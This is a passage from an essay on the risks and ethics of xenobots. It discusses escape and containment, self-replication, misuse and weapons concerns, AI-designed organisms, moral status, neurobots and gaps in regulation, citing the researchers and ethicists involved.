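Bongard's original reassurance, that xenobots have an unmodified genome, has a similar weakness. It means that they carry no engineered genes that could cause trouble elsewhere, but it does not make their behaviour predictable. Bongard said on Science Friday that frog DNA apparently "doesn't encode just frog," and the replicating xenobots, which had ordinary frog DNA, did something that no frog does. An ordinary genome also does not guarantee that an organism won't spread, since the African clawed frog has become invasive in several countries. And xenobots that detect or digest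 pollutants may need added genes, which would remove this safeguard.

The last barrier is the laboratory itself, and the conditions there suggest that an escaped xenobot would fare badly. The team keeps its xenobots in clean dishes with an antibiotic, at 14 to 20°C, and changes the water regularly. Even so, a fungus ruined one of the three C-shape trials. Falk Tauber, a specialist in bio-inspired technology at the University of Freiburg, told BBC Science Focus that xenobots "could not 'live' in the outside world."

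Jeantine Lunshof, the team's ethicist, asked early on what would happen if material left the laboratory. According to Seven Days, the team replied that frogs regularly shed the same kind of cells into the environment. This only partly answers her question, because the cells that frogs shed are not assembled into a ball that can swim.

Rough surroundings would be another obstacle, but a designer could overcome it by changing the organism's shape. In simulation, clutter on the floor of the dish stopped round xenobots from replicating. The algorithm then found bodies with raised undersides that passed over the clutter and made copies.

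Together, these limits make an outbreak of the 2021 xenobots very unlikely. Bongard told Seven Days that they were no more likely to escape and take over the world than a skin biopsy. Blackiston made the same comparison in an interview with IEEE EMBS, a society for engineers in medicine and biology. He said there was "no conceivable risk", but added the qualification "as the technology exists right now".

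### Release or containment

Bongard's plan to gather microplastics would change the technology and deliberately take xenobots out of the laboratory. The University of Vermont's November 2021 press release describes them as "entirely contained in a laboratory, easily extinguished", but that reassurance would no longer apply once the clean-up began, because nobody could reliably recover millions of millimetre-sized organisms from a river.

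If xenobots could not copy themselves, their biological limits might be enough to contain them. They would swim for a week or two and decay, and the remaining questions would be about what they moved and what ate them. Blackiston told Tufts Now that the researchers were working on sensors that could draw xenobots back to a collection point after a job, which would help if most of them responded.

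A swarm that copied itself would present a harder choice. If crews poured loose frog cells into the river, they could end the replication by stopping the supply, but they would have to deliver more and more cells as the swarm grew. If the xenobots could find their own raw material, they could multiply without the crews, who could no longer stop them by withholding cells. Bongard's exponential utility is much easier to imagine in this second, dangerous case.

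Levin told Nautilus that the team can "engineer their lifespans". To control the xenobots' spread, a built-in time limit would have to apply to their offspring too. Xenobots assemble offspring from loose cells and pass nothing on to them, so the limit would have to be in those cells already. It would therefore work only if people still supplied the cells.

A patient's body would suit biobots made from human cells far better than a river suits xenobots. Human cells thrive at body temperature, and a biobot made from the patient's own cells might avoid attack by the immune system. Anthrobots, which are made from human cells, already outlive xenobots. There is no sign that they would multiply in the body. Gumuskaya and colleagues describe each one growing from its own single cell, not from a pile of cells that other Anthrobots have gathered. The more immediate safety question is how a doctor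 would remove them if they stayed too long or settled in the wrong place.

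## Misuse, moral status and regulation

Even if xenobots never escape by accident, someone could use them to do harm. In a short comment on the ethics of computer-designed organisms, published in a biology journal in November 2020, Bongard, Levin and the team's ethicist, Jeantine Lunshof, conceded that malevolent people could make such organisms, just as they could make new viruses or bacteria. They thought that oversight would reduce the risk, but that a malicious project might be very hard to detect and would probably fall outside rules written for scientists.

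### The comparison with viruses

The three argued that this danger is far smaller than that posed by viruses, bacteria and gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population by biasing inheritance), which already reproduce well in the outside world. The xenobots of the time could not reproduce, lived less than 14 days and biodegraded completely. They concluded that society should study the technology vigorously to understand its risks, as it does with deadly infectious diseases, and should not stifle research for fear of hypothetical hazards.

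This describes the xenobots of 2020 well. An attacker would gain little from something that takes hours to carve, cannot steer and dies within two weeks. The comparison still held after researchers discovered a year later that xenobots can replicate, because they can do so only when somebody supplies loose frog cells.

However, the three expected the technology to change, so a low ranking among today's dangers does not show how risky later versions will be. They predicted biobots with longer lives, which would need kill switches, and warned that self-propagating ones would enter food chains not adapted to them. They also pointed out that an algorithm may reach its goal in a way the user did not want. They recommended making small changes in a controlled setting and watching the results closely. This is good practice, but it would not stop a laboratory that intended harm.

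Their case for more research also combines learning to detect or disable biobots, which mostly helps defenders, with making them cheaper to produce, longer-lived and easier to steer, which would help attackers as much as doctors.

### The "cookbook"

Bongard had made a similar comparison on Science Friday in January 2020, when he said xenobots were in some ways safer than alternatives such as "weaponized viruses" and some genetically engineered organisms. He was answering a question about escaping swarms, so he was discussing accidents rather than deliberate misuse.

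Later in the interview, the host asked whether the team could publish a cookbook so people could make their own xenobots. "That's exactly what we've done," Bongard replied. He hoped the founding paper would read like a cookbook to biologists, and that they would suggest better ways to build one.

Publishing the method lets other laboratories check the results. In 2020 it gave an amateur little help, because building the organisms depended on Blackiston's skill with forceps. But Bongard wants to remove that barrier with machines that print the AI's designs. If those machines become cheap, a published design will be much easier for anyone to use.

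The project also raises questions about misuse because it began with work for DARPA. The agency funds a good deal of basic science, so its support does not show that xenobots have a military purpose. The uses Bongard has proposed are all civilian.

### Weapons, garages and AI-designed viruses

The ethicists Coghlan and Leins worried in *Living robots* (2020) that people might adapt future biobots to carry harmful agents for warfare or assassination. They also thought 3D printing might one day make "garage" production possible. The first worry follows from the hope of using biobots to deliver drugs. A biobot that could find a chosen tissue and release a medicine there could also release a poison, though no xenobot can do either.

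The team wrote on its website, which Indiana University quotes in a blog post, that it doubted an AI would make harmful organisms more easily than "a talented biologist with bad intentions." It added that regulating the use and misuse of the technology should become a high priority as the technology matured.

That reply was fair for an algorithm that arranges blocks of skin and muscle, but it is now less convincing as a claim about AI in general. According to Georgetown University's *AI Can Now Bioengineer Viruses. Should We Let It?*, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used AI to design complete genomes for new viruses, some of which worked in the laboratory. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the scientists took care to ensure they could not infect animals or plants.

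The AI in that project writes genetic code, while Bongard's algorithm leaves the frog's genes alone and changes the body's shape. The viruses support his view that xenobots are less dangerous, since a virus can copy itself inside its host without a technician. But the comparison is now less reassuring about AI-designed life as a whole, because AI can help design viruses too.

### Giving a xenobot instructions

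Using a xenobot as a weapon would require controlling its behavior, and Bongard is working on such control. In *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026), Le, Blackiston, Bongard and colleagues tried to turn written instructions into electrical pulses that make a xenobot behave as asked. They used 155 archived recordings and ran no new experiments. Each recording shows one xenobot before and after a single 20-milliamp pulse lasting between 1 and 327 seconds.

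Longer pulses stopped the xenobots. Of those already moving, none of the 22 that received 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes of the pulse, compared with 17 of the 19 that received more than 220 seconds. For each instruction, the researchers' model estimates the chance that a pulse of d seconds will produce the requested behaviour:

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(β₀ + β₁z)</sup>), where z = (log d − m)/s

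Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of pulse length. The model computes β₀ and β₁ from the instruction's wording, and the sign of β₁ determines whether it chooses a long pulse or a short one. It learned from the scores of a commercial AI model, which rated plots of each xenobot's movement without access to the pulse length. In the test, it chose correctly between long and short pulses for all 26 new instructions, including ten phrased as negatives, such as "never let it come to rest".

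The pulse could make a xenobot stop, keep moving or speed up, but its length had no effect on which way the xenobot turned, so this is far from steering. Every xenobot in the archive also received a pulse, so the study could compare long pulses with short ones, but could not compare either with no pulse.

Le and colleagues describe a "refusing" interface, which would turn down a request if no pulse was likely to achieve it. Because the interface would check only whether a request is feasible, it would not screen out harmful ones.

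### The Andersons' questions

Susan and Michael Anderson, who specialise in machine ethics, told Sokol in 2020 that an uneducated public might see xenobots as "Frankenstein-like," but they worried more about how anyone would assess and regulate the organisms' toxicity, lifespan and hypothetical ability to reproduce. They wanted applied ethicists to help create the organisms, alongside scientists and engineers.

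Levin, not Bongard, replied that he regularly consulted an ethicist at Harvard's Wyss Institute and that research on frogs and their embryos already fell under ethical oversight. He added that it was "just nuts" to worry about xenobots in a world that already had natural and human-designed pathogens.

Levin answered the request for an ethicist but did not say who would assess the organisms or how. Lunshof took the question of assessment more seriously, telling Grow (2020) that engineering xenobots to reproduce would require "extensive multidisciplinary deliberation" and raise questions similar to those about gene drives.

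The team reported self-replication about 16 months later. Lunshof had imagined engineers deciding to give xenobots this ability, but when the team put the swimming xenobots among loose cells, it found that they already had it. A review that begins only when someone proposes a new ability would not cover one that appears unexpectedly.

### Whether a xenobot can be wronged

A being has moral status if its own interests count when people decide how to treat it. In 2020, Lunshof told Grow that she did not "as of now" regard xenobots as beings that can be wronged, though the frogs that supply the cells might be. The usual reason for thinking xenobots can't be wronged is that they have no neurons and so almost certainly feel nothing.

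Running a current through a dish for five minutes, as in the pulse recordings, would raise an obvious question about pain if the dish held a tadpole, but few people would think to ask it about a xenobot.

Lunshof, Levin and Bongard are more cautious in their comment. They write that the presence or absence of a nervous system does not by itself decide whether a being deserves moral consideration, since some simple life forms show preferences and learn without nerves. Coghlan and Leins give more weight to sentience, the capacity to feel, which they think biobots with nervous systems might eventually have. They also mention the broader view that every organism has some moral status, but it's unclear whether that would include xenobots, which may not be organisms.

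Coghlan and Leins also expected some people to object that making xenobots is "playing God". They noted that this objection may be a worry about risk and moral status, or a feeling that building life from the ground up is disrespectful. Lunshof's remarks to Grow partly answer it. She said that the life form is made in the laboratory but "the life itself is not", because the cells were already alive.

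Blackiston and Kriegman are wary of any suggestion that xenobots have minds. In the essay he and his colleagues wrote for their critics, Blackiston says that the data do not support press claims of cognition, and that he has removed his name from several articles that misrepresented the findings. Kriegman acknowledges that a xenobot sometimes seems to "decide" to turn around or become "interested" in an object, but says that bundles of motors do the same when something tips them into a new position. He says the most pressing ethical concern is arguably the carbon footprint of the computer simulations.

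### Brain-like patterns without a brain

Bongard's recent research makes the question of moral status harder. *Identification of brain-like complex information architectures in embryonic tissue of Xenopus laevis* (Varley, Pai and colleagues, October 2025) studied "basal" xenobots, which have not been carved, using statistical tools that neuroscientists developed for brains. Bongard was the last author, and Lunshof was a co-author.

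A companion paper that Bongard also co-wrote, by Blackiston, Dromiack and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing non-trivial information structures in aneural biological tissues via functional connectivity*, shows how this kind of analysis works. The researchers recorded changes in calcium, a common signal inside cells, across pieces of frog skin tissue before and after a puncture wound. They then calculated the mutual information between pairs of cells:

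I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is how often one cell is in state x while the other is in state y, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each state occurs overall. The result is zero if the cells vary independently, and it rises as the activity of one cell better predicts the activity of the other. Linking the cells that share information produces a map of the tissue, like the maps neuroscientists draw of brain regions that are active together.

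Varley and colleagues used measures that cover many parts of a system at once, and found patterns in the xenobots that also occur in brains. They offer three explanations but do not establish which is right. The patterns may have arisen independently in skin and brains, they may be by-products of other processes that many living things share, or they may help living things adapt their behaviour.

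The paper's evidence falls far short of showing that xenobots think, though readers could easily get that impression from Bongard's Bluesky post about it, with its comparison to adult human brains. Mutual information does not show that one cell influences another, since two cells that respond to the same chemical wave will also share information. Even real communication between cells would not show that the xenobot feels anything.

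Neuroscientists have found that these statistics change with a person's cognitive or clinical state, so they could be taken as signs of a mind. If a xenobot, a ball of skin cells, has the same patterns, either it deserves more concern than most people would give it, or the patterns alone are poor evidence of a mind. The second seems more likely, especially if the patterns are by-products.

### Adding neurons

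On Science Friday in 2020, Bongard raised the idea of adding neural tissue to xenobots and said the computer might find ways to give them eyes, noses and chemical sensors. Levin's laboratory has since built neurobots, which contain neurons, without Bongard's involvement.

*Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* reports that the implanted cells were active in every neurobot the researchers recorded. Neurobots also moved in more complex ways than biobots without neurons. When the researchers added a drug that blocks one of the nervous system's calming signals, most neurobots' movements became more complex, while most ordinary biobots' became simpler.

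The researchers could not link the activity of particular neurons to particular movements because the neurobots kept rotating out of focus. Genes involved in vision were more active in neurobots, but nobody has tested whether neurobots respond to light. These findings do not show that a neurobot can feel pain, but researchers can no longer argue that all frog biobots lack neurons. They will need other evidence about pain, such as whether a neurobot detects damage and learns to avoid it.

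### What the rules cover

Bongard said on Science Friday that xenobots were "definitely covered" by US animal-welfare regulations and that, to regulators, "these are simply frogs". He added that scientists might have to work with regulators on new rules as the designs came to look less like frogs. He did not say what those rules should contain.

Treating the organisms as frogs gives them only limited protection. The main federal law, the Animal Welfare Act, covers only warm-blooded animals, so laboratory frogs are protected mostly by conditions attached to public research funding. A privately funded company might not be bound by those conditions.

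University animal care committees review the experiments, and the one at Tufts approved the neurobot work. The committees examine how many animals a project uses, how researchers treat them and whether they might suffer. Their review protects the frogs that supply the eggs, but it is not designed to assess whether someone could misuse a published method or how a swarm would affect a river.

Bongard cites the lack of genetic engineering as a safety advantage, but it may also mean less scrutiny. Many biosafety rules apply to work with altered genes or dangerous microbes, and a xenobot built from unmodified frog cells involves neither.

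Biobots made from human cells raise questions about the donor's consent rather than the protection of laboratory animals. Lunshof helped develop "open consent" for the Personal Genome Project, whose participants agree to unrestricted and unknown future uses of their data. She told Grow in 2020 that only the project's material came with full and valid consent for research as new as human biobots.

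In a 2021 article, *Will self-replicating xenobots cure diseases, yield new bioweapons...*, Coghlan and Leins write that the Biological Weapons Convention and other treaties ban any hostile use of xenobots, but that uses outside warfare are "less clearly regulated". The ban on weapons is also hard to enforce, because the convention has no system of inspections. A malicious project could therefore go undetected, a problem Bongard and his co-authors conceded in 2020.

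Coghlan and Leins do not think current xenobot research is too dangerous to do, though they say future work might be. They suggest human genome editing as a precedent. In 2017, the US national academies advised limiting heritable edits to compelling medical purposes, under strict oversight. A January 2020 article in The Conversation had gone further, raising the question of whether homemade xenobots would warrant a moratorium until regulations were in place. A moratorium now would stop much harmless laboratory work. It would make more sense to require extra review when a team plans to release biobots, add neurons or make them replicate without supplied cells, whatever species the cells come from.

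Bongard's field has begun to involve government officials. In July 2025, the University of Vermont hosted the first Workshop on Computationally Designed Organisms, for selected people from universities, industry and government. The organisers modelled it on the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, so their main aim was to launch the field rather than regulate it.

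### The ethicist in the laboratory

Lunshof's job is to ask the questions that formal review leaves out. The Wyss Institute's *Jeantine Lunshof* describes her as a full-time ethicist who works in the laboratory, with xenobots among her main subjects. She told Grow that scientists come to her desk to ask whether something is acceptable or crosses a line. She doesn't see it as her role to draw boundaries for them, and she thinks science changes ethical arguments more than the reverse.

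Some of her colleagues think the project puts her reputation at risk. She told Seven Days that social scientists had accused her of "being in the wrong camp" and giving the research her seal of approval. She called it "completely wrong" to think that she makes research legitimate by not condemning it. She said she could take anything she found unacceptable to the universities' review boards.

Lunshof's denial is reasonable as a description of her own work, but she cannot control how others use her presence. When the Andersons asked for ethicists to be involved, Levin reassured them partly by citing his consultations with one. Lunshof has also co-written papers with Levin and Bongard, so she is not an independent check on them. Working inside the laboratory lets her raise concerns before an experiment begins, when it is still easy to change. An outside reviewer would usually see the work later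 but would find it easier to say no.
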